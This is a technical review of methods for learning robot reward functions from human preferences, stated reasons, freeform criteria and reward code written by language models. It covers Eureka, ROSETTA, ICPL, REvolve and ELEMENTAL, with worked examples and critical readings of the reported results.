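Someone who has just chosen between two options can often say which features decided the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collect this information using the mushroom-picking task of Sumers and colleagues. They ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer overall and which has the better size, colour and so on. The training loss is a weighted average of the Bradley-Terry loss for the overall choice and the same loss for each feature.

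They also ask people to describe which features mattered, and assume that the unmentioned features did not. The program can then create new comparisons by swapping the values of unmentioned features between the two options while keeping the person's choice. One answer with five unmentioned features yields up to 31 extra comparisons.

In the mug comparison, the person prefers the path (1,0) to the path (0,1). If they say the laptop is the reason, the program swaps the second feature between the two paths and adds a comparison in which (1,1) is preferred to (0,0).

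Under hypothesis C, which has weights (1,−1), the person wants the mug away from both the laptop and themselves. The original choice fits C better than A, with a probability of 0.88 under C and 0.73 under A. But C gives both options in the swapped comparison a reward of zero, so the probability of that choice is 0.5 under C and again 0.73 under A. Multiplying the probabilities of the two choices gives 0.44 for C and 0.53 for A, so the swap moves the learner towards A, the hypothesis that only the laptop matters.

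On the mushroom task and a flight-booking task, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a learner that used only the overall choices. In a user study, the extra questions did not significantly increase labelling effort.

Swapping requires a list of features whose values the program can exchange, and a reward to which each feature adds separately. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without having a view on bounciness, colour or size. Asking that person about features would only produce noise.

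### ReCouPLe: making the reason explain the choice

ReCouPLe works without a list of features. It comes from the 2026 paper by Hwang and colleagues with the toy-box example, where a learner can mistake a preference for large boxes for a preference for red ones. Like the method for comparative phrases, it represents trajectories and sentences as vectors. The reward is the product of the trajectory's vector φ(τ) and a vector θ for the task description, such as "pick up the larger cube":

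r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ

The reason, such as "the cube is larger", has a vector ψ. Both sentence vectors come from a T5 model that training leaves unchanged. Only the network that produces φ learns anything. For each comparison with a reason, training has three steps:

1. Split the trajectory's vector into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:
   φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.
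   The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ.
2. Apply the Bradley-Terry model to r∥ alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice.
3. Keep the remainder from explaining it.

The third step has two versions. Let d∥ and d⊥ be the differences in r∥ and r⊥ between the preferred trajectory and the other one. The equality version adds the penalty d⊥², which is zero only if the remainder gives both trajectories the same reward. The inequality version instead adds

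−log σ(d∥ − d⊥) − log σ(d∥ + d⊥)

The first term trains the learner to make the stated reason count for more than the remainder. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the whole reward. Both versions also limit the share of the reward that can lie along the reason, since otherwise the network could put the whole reward there.

The inequality version is closely related to the swap from pragmatic feature preferences. If the two trajectories exchanged everything except the part along the reason, the difference in reward between them would be d∥ − d⊥. The first term is therefore the Bradley-Terry loss for a swapped comparison. For any given d∥, the sum of the two terms is smallest when d⊥ is zero, so this version also pulls d⊥ towards zero, but less strongly when d⊥ is large.

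An example shows what the method can and cannot separate. Let ψ = (1,0) and θ = (1,1), so r∥ is the first number in the trajectory's vector and r⊥ is the second. The small blue box has the vector (0,0), and the table shows three ways the network could represent the large red box.

| What the network has learned | Vector for the large red box | Ordinary loss | Loss on the reason alone | Equality penalty |
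|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, along the reason | (1,0) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Redness, in the remainder | (0,1) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Redness, along the reason | (1,0) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

Ordinary comparisons can't distinguish the three possibilities. ReCouPLe rules out the second, but not the third. Its losses don't connect the word "larger" to size, because the network that takes the boxes as input starts with no learned link between words and what they refer to.

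A second task can break this tie if the larger cube is blue there and the person gives the same reason, because a network that has encoded redness along that direction will get the new comparisons wrong. The experiments with misleading colours always train ReCouPLe on tasks with opposite colour patterns. Someone who teaches a single task with the same two boxes would probably get much less help from their reasons than the toy-box example suggests.

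### After the colours swap

In the main tests, a simulated arm had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still favoured the trajectory with the larger cube. They tested some networks that received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers, and others that received camera images.

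They compared ReCouPLe with a learner that ignored reasons and with a baseline adapted from pragmatic feature preferences. This baseline treats the reason's vector as a single feature and adds a Bradley-Terry loss on that feature to the ordinary loss. The table gives average accuracy over the tasks in each test. Guessing would score 50%.

| Accuracy after the swap | Two tasks, numbers | Four tasks, numbers | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
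|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Adapted baseline | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

Reasons helped most with images, where colour was an easy shortcut. In the two-task test, the learner without reasons chose correctly in only 16.7% of the picking comparisons, so it was mostly following colour. But in the four-task test with numbers, the equality version was only 1.4 points better than ignoring reasons, and the inequality version was worse. Training on more tasks with conflicting colours had already removed much of the confusion.

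In the two-task test with numbers, adding reasons raised picking accuracy more than collecting ten times as many comparisons did. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy from 57.3% to 69.3% without reasons, and from 73.3% to 91.3% with reasons in the equality version.

Without the third step of the method, ReCouPLe's average accuracy in the four-task test with numbers fell to 74.5%, below the 86.4% of the learner that ignored reasons. Rewarding the stated feature is apparently not enough if the learner can still use the other features.

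This also makes the comparison with pragmatic feature preferences less informative. The adapted baseline leaves out the swaps because there are no explicit feature values to exchange, but the original method uses them to keep unmentioned features out of the reward. The results show that ReCouPLe beats a simple extra loss for the reason in most of these tests. They don't show that it beats the method of Peng and colleagues where a feature list exists.

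People may not want to explain every choice, and ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the equality version scored 78.3% on the picking task, compared with 82.0% with reasons for all of them and 60.0% for the learner without reasons. It also worked with varied wording, and accuracy rose to 86.7% when 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", replaced the single sentence.

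### Carrying a reason over to a new task

A reason given in one task, such as "lifts puck cleanly", may also apply in another. Hwang and colleagues trained the reward on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and carrying it past a wall. They then tested it on picking up and placing the puck without a wall, a task for which it had no comparisons.

The equality version predicted 66.3% of preferences in the new task and the inequality version 62.7%. The adapted baseline scored 55.3% and the learner without reasons 54.7%, barely above chance. Both versions did transfer to the new task, but a reward that misjudges roughly a third of pairs is still a weak guide. Even in the related training task of carrying the puck past a wall, no method exceeded 66%.

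These tests used many different reasons, and the researchers expected the equality version to do worse because the remainder often contains other legitimate reasons. The inequality version was slightly better on average in the three training tasks but worse in the new one. It was clearly better in another test with varied reasons, where the background colour was misleading. After the colours changed, it scored 79.3% and 90.0% on the two pushing tasks in that test, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the equality version.

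### Judging each criterion separately

ReCouPLe uses reasons to improve a single score. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate score for each criterion. In the paper's example, a robot has to put toast on a plate. In one attempt it drops the toast, and in another it succeeds but handles the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. People asked which attempt is better overall may answer differently from one pair to the next. They can more easily say which was cleaner and which had the better result.

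In Freeform Preference Learning, or FPL, an annotator watches two full attempts side by side and says which is better on each criterion, or that they are equal. A single reward model learns all the criteria, using the Bradley-Terry loss with the name of the criterion ℓ as an extra input:

P(τ₁ better than τ₂ on ℓ) = σ(r(τ₁ | ℓ) − r(τ₂ | ℓ))

The reward model is a version of Qwen, a pretrained model that processes images and text. Its input is the video and a question about the score on one criterion, such as "speed". Because the criterion's name is ordinary text, the model can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same criterion. Unlike the network in ReCouPLe, it has also learned some of the relationships between words and images during pretraining.

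In FPL, Torne and colleagues score every recorded attempt on each criterion and train a robot control model to reproduce the attempts, with the scores written into its instructions. This lets several scores guide one behaviour without adding them up, as in a weighted sum of features. The training instruction for one attempt might be "put the toast in the plate", followed by a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, where 0 is average. When the robot is in use, someone enters high scores instead. The robot's new attempts can go back to the annotators for another round.

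Torne and colleagues tested FPL on four tasks with a Franka arm, running each method 20 times per task. They compared FPL with two versions of learning from overall preferences. One used the same number of video pairs as FPL, and the other used many more pairs to make up for having only one label per pair.

| Success rate | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into a chosen bowl | Average |
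|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPL | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Copying demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

FPL's average in these four real tasks is 38 percentage points above the next best. The abstract reports that figure as the improvement across both real and simulated tasks. The gap falls to 33 points without the cube task, which tests whether a user can tell the robot which of three bowls to use, because the other methods offered no way to do so.

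The comparison with more pairs is the most informative. For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs on about five criteria each. The alternative used 1,492 overall preferences and succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, while FPL succeeded in 14. The advantage therefore came from separating the criteria, not from having more labels. (For the shorts, matching the number of labels would have taken too long, so the researchers only made sure that the alternative received more annotation time than FPL.)

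Each label also took less time, because annotators could give several after watching one pair of videos. Torne and colleagues report that each label was about 1.85 times faster to give. At that rate, a pair with five criteria takes around 2.7 times as long to label as a pair with one overall judgement.

The simulated tasks used a fixed list of criteria with a separate output for each, so they test the value of separate criteria but not of language. When a robot had to put two objects into the correct containers in the correct order, it succeeded 84% of the time with FPL and 79% with overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. In another task, the recordings showed the robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. Because FPL's robot had learned "right peg" and "fast" separately, it could combine them, and it placed the nut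 on the right peg in about a quarter less time than the fastest alternative.

"Freeform" fits some of these experiments better than others, because the researchers set the criteria in advance for three of the four real tasks. The paper is inconsistent about one of the three, folding shorts. It lists the criteria as predefined but also describes annotators writing their own, first about whether the robot made each fold and later about whether it left wrinkles.

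For the toast, annotators chose their own words and produced 41 different labels, which covered just six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up more than 280 times in 295 pairs. The annotators' wording varied much more than their criteria, which supports using language to name criteria. But this task only weakly tests whether the reward model can handle a criterion that few annotators mention.

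### When the reason is incomplete or wrong

All of these methods trust what people say about their preferences, but they draw different conclusions from what people leave out.

| Method | Who supplied the words in the experiments | What the method infers from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative phrases | Participants in the user studies; in simulation, a program using GPT-3.5's variations on hand-written phrases | Other phrases would have improved the movement less |
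| Pragmatic feature preferences | People, in the mushroom user study | Unmentioned features did not affect the choice |
| ReCouPLe | A program, in every test | The rest of the trajectory did not affect the choice |
| FPL | Researchers for most of the real tasks, annotators for the toast | Nothing |

An honest but incomplete reason can mislead the learner. Suppose hypothesis C is true, so the person wants the mug away from both the laptop and themselves. They make the mug comparison ten times, always choose the path that avoids the laptop and stays far from them, and always give the laptop as the reason. If A and C start equally likely, the ten choices alone bring the learner's belief in C to 0.87. With the swapped comparisons added, its belief in A is 0.87 instead. The learner becomes confident that the person doesn't mind hot coffee near them, because they never mentioned it as a reason.

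The inequality version of ReCouPLe uses the same two terms, so it would reach the same result here. The equality version would move towards A even faster. The problem would be smaller if people gave different reasons for different comparisons, since a feature in the remainder for one comparison can be the stated reason for another.

A false reason is worse. Suppose the person chose the path only because it kept the robot out of their way, but says it was because of the laptop. They may not have noticed what bothered them, or may find the laptop easier to explain. The choice alone fits both motives equally well. After the swap, the laptop motive is 2.7 times as likely as the true one, so the learner would have done better without the explanation.

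ReCouPLe's experiments include a little of this kind of error. In the puck tasks, the program calculates how much each feature contributed to the difference in reward and names one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its contribution. If three features contributed 2, 1 and −0.5, it would name the main one 69% of the time, the secondary one 25% and the one that counted against the choice 6%. Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, because the program works from the true contributions, whereas people may name whatever is easiest to put into words. In the cube tasks, the reason is always true and complete. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reliable reasons and that real ones may be noisy.

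FPL is less exposed to these errors because it doesn't ask why someone prefers an attempt. An annotator can say which attempt was faster or cleaner without knowing what drove their overall impression. If nobody mentions a criterion, the robot learns nothing about it. The robot could still behave badly as a result, but it doesn't get false evidence that the criterion is unimportant.

A drawback of FPL is that it doesn't learn how much each criterion matters. The user has to enter a target score for each one, and Torne and colleagues list the choice of these scores as an open problem. If the user asks for more speed and more care than the robot can manage at once, the annotators' judgements don't determine which one the robot should prioritize.

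## Reward code written by language models and revised from human judgements

Freeform Preference Learning leaves the user to decide how much speed or care the robot should aim for. A language model can make these decisions too if it writes the whole reward function as a program, including the weights and thresholds. Such a program is called reward code. ALGAE used a language model to write single features as code, but set their weights from demonstrations.

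The process usually has four steps, which repeat:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the variables in the simulator, such as the positions of the mug and the laptop.
2. It writes a program that calculates a reward from these variables.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy, the rule that picks the robot's actions, to earn as much of this reward as possible.
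4. The language model receives information about the trained policy and revises the program.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds a check after the second step. The program is run and any error messages are returned to the language model, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. The check doesn't catch programs that run without errors but reward the wrong behaviour.

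### A reward program for the mug

A program for the mug task could look like this, with distances in metres:

```python
def reward(path, laptop, goal):
    reached = 1 if distance(path[-1], goal) < 0.02 else 0
    clearance = min(distance(p, laptop) for p in path)
    return 10 * reached - 3 * length(path) + 10 * clearance
```

The robot earns 10 points for delivering the mug, loses 3 for every metre it travels and gains 1 for every 10 centimetres between the laptop and the closest point of the path. Suppose it has only three options. It can carry the mug 1 metre straight over the laptop, take a 1.2-metre detour that stays 30 centimetres clear, or stay where it is, half a metre from the laptop. The table shows the reward for each option as the weight on clearance changes.

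| Weight on clearance | Straight path | Detour | Staying put | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 5.0 | Takes the detour |
| −10 | 7.0 | 3.4 | −5.0 | Carries coffee over the laptop |
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.5 | Carries coffee over the laptop |
| 100 | 7.0 | 36.4 | 50.0 | Never delivers the mug |

All four versions run without errors. A reader would probably notice the minus sign, but the right weight depends on the other terms and on the distances in the room.

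Language models are not very good at choosing the numbers in reward code. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a four-legged robot learning to moonwalk. The language model set the robot's torso height to 0.3 metres, but when asked for a reason, it described the value as arbitrary.

The problem grows when the program scores every moment of a movement instead of the finished path. Researchers often prefer this dense reward because it gives the robot feedback long before it reaches the goal. But a dense reward usually has more terms, and each needs a suitable scale.

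### Eureka's search over programs

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, Eureka, that finds good numbers for the reward code by trying many programs. Eureka gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and asks it for 16 reward programs. It trains a policy on each one and scores the policies with a fitness function, a measure of success that comes with the task. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations on the best program. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task, so it can try up to 400 programs.

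A fitness score doesn't show which part of a program needs to change. Eureka therefore has each program output its terms separately and records their values at intervals during training. If the clearance term in the mug program stayed flat while the others rose, GPT-4 could infer that the policy wasn't learning from it and rescale or rewrite it. On nine tasks, leaving out these records lowered the average score by 28.6%. Sampling 16 programs and then 16 revisions also worked better than sampling 32 first attempts.

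Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. However, Eureka could choose among hundreds of programs using the same measure of success as the final test. The result is good evidence that searching with a reliable success measure works, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 understands what makes a good reward.

People can contribute to the search by supplying a starting program. Ma and colleagues replaced the output of Eureka's first round with a reward written by an expert. On every task they tried, the result was better than both the expert's reward and Eureka's usual result, even when the expert's reward was poor. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them, which Eureka does by trial and error.

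People can also replace the fitness function with written comments. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run this way, then showed 20 people side-by-side videos of it and a humanoid trained with Eureka's original reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a little more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait. The test covers only one task, but it shows that a reward can score well on a fitness function without producing the behaviour people like best.

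### Written comments in Text2Reward and ROSETTA

In Text2Reward, a person watches a video of the trained policy and sees a graph of its progress during training, but doesn't see the code. They write what is wrong with the policy, and their comment goes into the language model's next prompt. For example, the instruction to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up it should be. After watching the result, the person could write that the torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and the next program produced the right pose.

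Xie and colleagues measured the effect of comments on a task in which an arm stacks one cube on another. They gave two rounds of comments on programs from two kinds of prompt, one with an example of expert code from another task and one without. The comments raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when the prompt included the example. The improvement was smaller without it, apparently because the first programs were worse.

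The researchers wrote these comments themselves. As their rule required, they looked only at the video and the graph, but they knew how reward functions work and what kind of comment would help. In their better-known result, which involved no comments, the generated programs trained policies about as well as expert-written rewards or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, a system from 2025, used paid annotators and let them change the goal as they went along. In one example, the annotator asks, "can it start further back?" and, after the next video, says, "no, get it to the center." The system has to work out that "it" is the ball, that "no" rejects the robot's performance and not its goal, and that the earlier request still applies. ROSETTA divides the work into three stages:

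- GPT-4o receives the comment, earlier comments, images of the robot's movement and data about the scene. It rewrites the comment as a clear request.
- GPT-4o then turns the request into a plan with a reward for each step.
- Another language model, o1-mini, writes several versions of the program, using the plan and a checklist of advice about reward design.

The system trains a policy on up to three versions from each run of these stages, and the annotator picks the best result. The annotator therefore writes one comment and makes one choice between videos at each step.

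The annotators gave 116 comments on simulated robots, in 35 sequences of two to four. The annotators were more satisfied after 86% of the comments. The policies had an average success rate of 87%, but that figure measures success by the goal in the generated code, which might not be the annotator's goal. A version without the first stage scored higher on this measure because it often made only small changes to the previous reward, so the robot succeeded at a task that the annotator no longer wanted.

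Srivastava and colleagues report 33% higher human satisfaction with ROSETTA than with Eureka and Text2Reward. They gave all three methods a single round, although the other two are designed to improve over several rounds towards a fixed goal. ROSETTA did better on every type of comment except corrections, where the person wants the same task done properly, so its advantage seems to come from following changes of mind. Annotators could word their comments freely, but the researchers asked them not to refer to the past, as in "pause, then continue", because the reward programs had almost no access to it.

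### Choosing the best and worst of six videos

A person may recognise good behaviour without being able to describe it. With In-Context Preference Learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), people only have to choose. A language model writes six reward programs, the system trains a policy on each, and the person picks the best and worst from videos of the six policies. After five rounds, they pick an overall winner.

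This takes 11 choices in total. The paper counts them as 49 comparisons because finding the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. The language model receives the code of the best and worst programs, the values of their terms during training, and a record of how the best program changed from round to round, but not the videos.

As with the large red box, the choice doesn't show the language model which of the many differences between the best and worst programs mattered. Yu and colleagues suggest that future work let people explain their preferences.

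Most of ICPL's experiments used a simulated judge that always picked the programs with the highest and lowest scores on the true task. In a separate experiment, five volunteers chose the programs. The table compares the results of both approaches with those of 30 programs that the language model wrote without feedback. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated judge | Real volunteers |
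|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged "Ant" | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The results with the simulated judge are too favourable on four of the five tasks, where the volunteers' choices produced between 9% and 67% of the improvement that the judge's choices did. The results also varied a lot between runs, and Yu and colleagues claim an improvement with real people on only three tasks.

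They also report that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than conventional preference learning. Much of this advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge. On the Ant task, the best conventional learner scored 8.54 after 15,000 simulated comparisons, while the programs the language model wrote without any feedback reached 9.35. The conventional learners had neither a description of the task nor the simulator's code.

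The strongest case for human choices comes from Yu and colleagues, who wanted a simulated humanoid to jump like a real person, a task that nobody knew how to score. The most common result was a hop in which the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This hop would have scored well on a simple measure of height, but later rounds of revision did little to make it more human-like. In the first round, a volunteer instead picked a robot that tried to jump with both legs and failed to leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

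Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the ICPL jump to the best jump from programs written without feedback. But they all judged the same two methods on a single task, which only two volunteers had worked on, so the vote doesn't show how reliably other people could teach such a jump.

### Human votes as the fitness score in REvolve

Eureka and ICPL build each new round of programs on the best program from the previous round. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue that this can discard useful ideas too early. REvolve keeps a population of programs, and GPT-4 creates new ones by changing one part of a program or combining the best parts of two.

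People decide which programs survive. In each generation, ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of videos, choose the better one or call it a tie, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. The system turns the choices into Elo ratings. These use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, so they are a reward learned from comparisons, but they score whole policies instead of features. Programs with higher ratings are more likely to become parents of new ones. GPT-4 receives the parent programs and the ticked comments.

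Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. They also ran Eureka with human feedback, and ran versions of both systems with a hand-written fitness function in place of that feedback. New evaluators then compared the best policies, and the table gives the resulting Elo ratings.

| | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
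| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, written fitness function | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, written fitness function | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback improved both REvolve and Eureka on all three tasks. REvolve scored 46 to 72 Elo points higher with human feedback than without it, which on the usual Elo scale means that evaluators would prefer its behaviour about 57% to 60% of the time. That is a modest gain for up to 200 human judgements per generation over seven generations. Eureka gained 79 to 123 points, so human feedback appears to matter more when the search is weaker. Each method ran only twice because training took a long time.

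A human driver reached a rating of 1586, only slightly above REvolve's 1575. But when REvolve's best reward was used to train a new policy in heavier traffic, the car lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all of them. Eureka's reward did worse, at 99 steps. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, in which case a better reward would not have been enough.

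### Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing

One of the programs in the Eureka paper contains a mistake like those in the mug example. Ma and colleagues use it to show how GPT-4 improves its code. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand, and GPT-4 adds an "angular velocity penalty" that applies when the object spins faster than 0.5, but the penalty shrinks as the speed rises. It is 0.2 points just above the threshold and about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so a robot already over the limit can reduce the penalty by spinning the object faster.

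The policy might still have done well, since Eureka selects programs by their results, not by whether each term matches its name. But someone who checked only the names of the terms would misunderstand what the program rewards. Reward code is easier to inspect than a neural network, but only if the reader works through the formulas.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a generated reward for walking that used the right three quantities: forward speed, upright posture and torso height. But it penalised the robot for walking faster than 1 metre per second or standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which is a mistake in that task. The paper also describes generated code that "actively rewards not locomoting". The paper's method adds a second reward, learned from comparisons, which had to cancel out part of the generated reward before it could help.

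*CoRe* (2026) similarly combines code with a learned reward. It revises the code using preferences and trains the learned reward on a vision-language model's judgements of videos. The learned reward can capture things that are hard to program, but it reflects the model's judgements, which may differ from what a particular person wants.

A program can't reward something that its variables don't describe, just as a weighted sum can't reward a feature it lacks. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that reward code can then be precise but still misaligned with the intended behaviour. For example, if the simulator doesn't record how full the mug is, no program can reward a wide detour only when the mug is full.

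Errors can also survive from one revision to the next. In one ROSETTA run, the code set the target for the robot's gripper 10 centimetres above an apple. The robot still learned the first task. The language model then copied the mistake into the next program, and the robot repeatedly tried to pick up the apple without lowering its gripper far enough.

### Who decides whether the robot succeeded

Eureka needs a fitness function to compare reward programs. Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who can write a good measure of success could arguably write a good reward just as easily. The objection is convincing for driving or a human-like jump, but not for stacking cubes. Code can easily check whether one cube is on top of another, but a reward that guides an arm through reaching, grasping, placing and letting go is much harder to write.

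Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, have the language model write the success measure as well as the reward code. Their system, LEARN-Opt, needs only a description of the robot and the task, and they report results comparable to Eureka's or better. They found that the average program fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one.

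Removing the person from this step saves work, but the same misunderstanding may then affect both the reward and the test. If the language model interprets "lie down" as lying on the robot's back, it could write a reward for that pose and a test that counts it as success, whereas a person watching the video would notice the mistake.

People can't always judge success from a video either. Yu and colleagues excluded one task, in which a robotic dog follows random commands, from their human experiment because viewers couldn't tell whether the dog had obeyed.

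### A trained policy before every judgement

In all four systems with human feedback, people judge the behaviour of trained policies, not the reward code, so they can't give feedback until training finishes.

| System | Policies trained | Human input |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | 1 per program | 1 comment after each training run |
| ICPL | 6 per round | 2 choices per round and 1 at the end |
| REvolve | 16 per generation | Up to 200 paired choices per generation, with comments |
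| ROSETTA | Up to 3 per run of the pipeline | 1 comment and 1 choice per step |

ICPL's volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds. Each generation of REvolve took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors for the driving task, and about 24 hours for each of the other two tasks. Seven generations of driving would therefore take about 15 days. Comparing these methods only by the number of human judgements leaves out this time. DemPref could present its next question as soon as it had updated its estimate of the weights.

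Some later systems revise reward code with less training. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CARD uses feedback on trajectories, without training a new policy in every round, and PROF extends the approach to data collected in advance. This may miss some mistakes, because a program can rank all the recorded trajectories correctly and still give its highest reward to behaviour that isn't among them, such as leaving the mug where it is. Training a policy can reveal such behaviour, because training steers the policy towards whatever earns the most reward.

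## Fitting language-generated reward code to demonstrations

People can record a demonstration before any reward code exists or any policy has been trained. The demonstration gives information about the relative size of the reward terms, which is what language models are worst at choosing. In the reward program for the mug, the robot took the detour only if the weight on clearance was between 2 and 32. One demonstration of the detour therefore rules out every weight outside that range, provided the demonstrator picked the best path.

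ELEMENTAL uses demonstrations to fit the weights in generated code, and PROF uses them to choose between complete programs.

### ELEMENTAL: features from a language model, weights from IRL

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, argue that language models can identify what matters in a task but are poorly equipped for the mathematical trade-offs between terms. ELEMENTAL therefore asks GPT-4o only for features. ALGAE divides the work in a similar way, but its main tests supplied all the features except one. ELEMENTAL starts with none and works as follows:

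1. GPT-4o receives the simulator's code, a description of the task and images of a demonstration. For walking robots, a single image overlays several moments of the movement. For manipulation, robotics experts pick four key frames. GPT-4o returns a program that calculates the features.
2. IRL starts with equal weights and trains a policy on the resulting reward. It compares the policy's features with those of the demonstrations, adjusts the weights and continues training. It does this five times.
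3. GPT-4o receives the average features of the demonstrations and of the policy, along with the learned weights. It rewrites the feature program to reduce the mismatch, and IRL starts again. There are three rounds in total.

The adjustment in the second step is

g = average features of the demonstrations − average features of the policy

w ← w + g/‖g‖₁, then w ← w/‖w‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrations become more probable if the weights move towards the demonstrated features and away from the features of the trajectories that the current weights favour. ELEMENTAL uses the trained policy as a sample of those trajectories.

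GPT-4o still influences the weights through the units it chooses. A feature with large values dominates g, because the division rescales all the features together.

In one example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. These were the results of the first round:

| Feature | Demonstration | Learned policy | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.107 |
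| Heading in the right direction | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.201 |

The negative weights penalise the humanoid for staying upright and running straight, probably because the policy did both more than the demonstrator. IRL adjusts the reward to match the demonstration, so the learned reward favours the demonstrator's slight lean, even though the lean was probably a side effect of running fast.

GPT-4o then rescaled the features and added sideways speed as a new one. In the second round, the weight on uprightness rose to 0.253, and the humanoid lasted an average of 932 out of 1,000 steps, up from 691. The weight on heading was still slightly negative.

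### What the gains of 42.3% and 41.3% measure

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated tasks from IsaacGym, a set of robotics environments. For each task, they collected five demonstrations from policies trained by reinforcement learning, not from people. The table gives the best of three runs. Each task has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Task | IRL without language | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | True reward | Gain over Eureka |
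|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 28.15 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 260.14 | 8% |
| Balancing a ball | 162.06 | 454.18 | 464.40 | 461.90 | 2% |
| Flying a quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.27 | −36% |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 71% |
| Four-legged "Ant" | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 | 23% |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 5.07 | 24% |
| Robotic dog (Anymal) | −2.22 | −4.24 | −0.83 | −0.03 | 80% |
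| Allegro Hand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 23.70 | 107% |
| Shadow Hand | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.15 | Set to 100% |

The reported 42.3% gain in task success is the average of the relative gains in the last column, not a rise of 42.3 percentage points in the success rate. Eureka never produced a working program for the Shadow Hand, so Chen and colleagues counted that task as a 100% gain. The median gain is 24%.

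Eureka had no demonstrations, so comparing it with ELEMENTAL doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the weights. IRL without language had demonstrations but no generated features, and it failed on most tasks. As in ALGAE's experiments, the demonstrations were far more useful once a language model had supplied a short list of features.

Chen and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones. For the robotic dog, Eureka's reward had a correlation of −0.86 with the true reward, so it mostly rewarded the wrong behaviour. The correlation for ELEMENTAL's reward was 0.97. GPT-4o made fewer coding errors when it wrote only features. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's first programs ran, compared with less than half of Eureka's.

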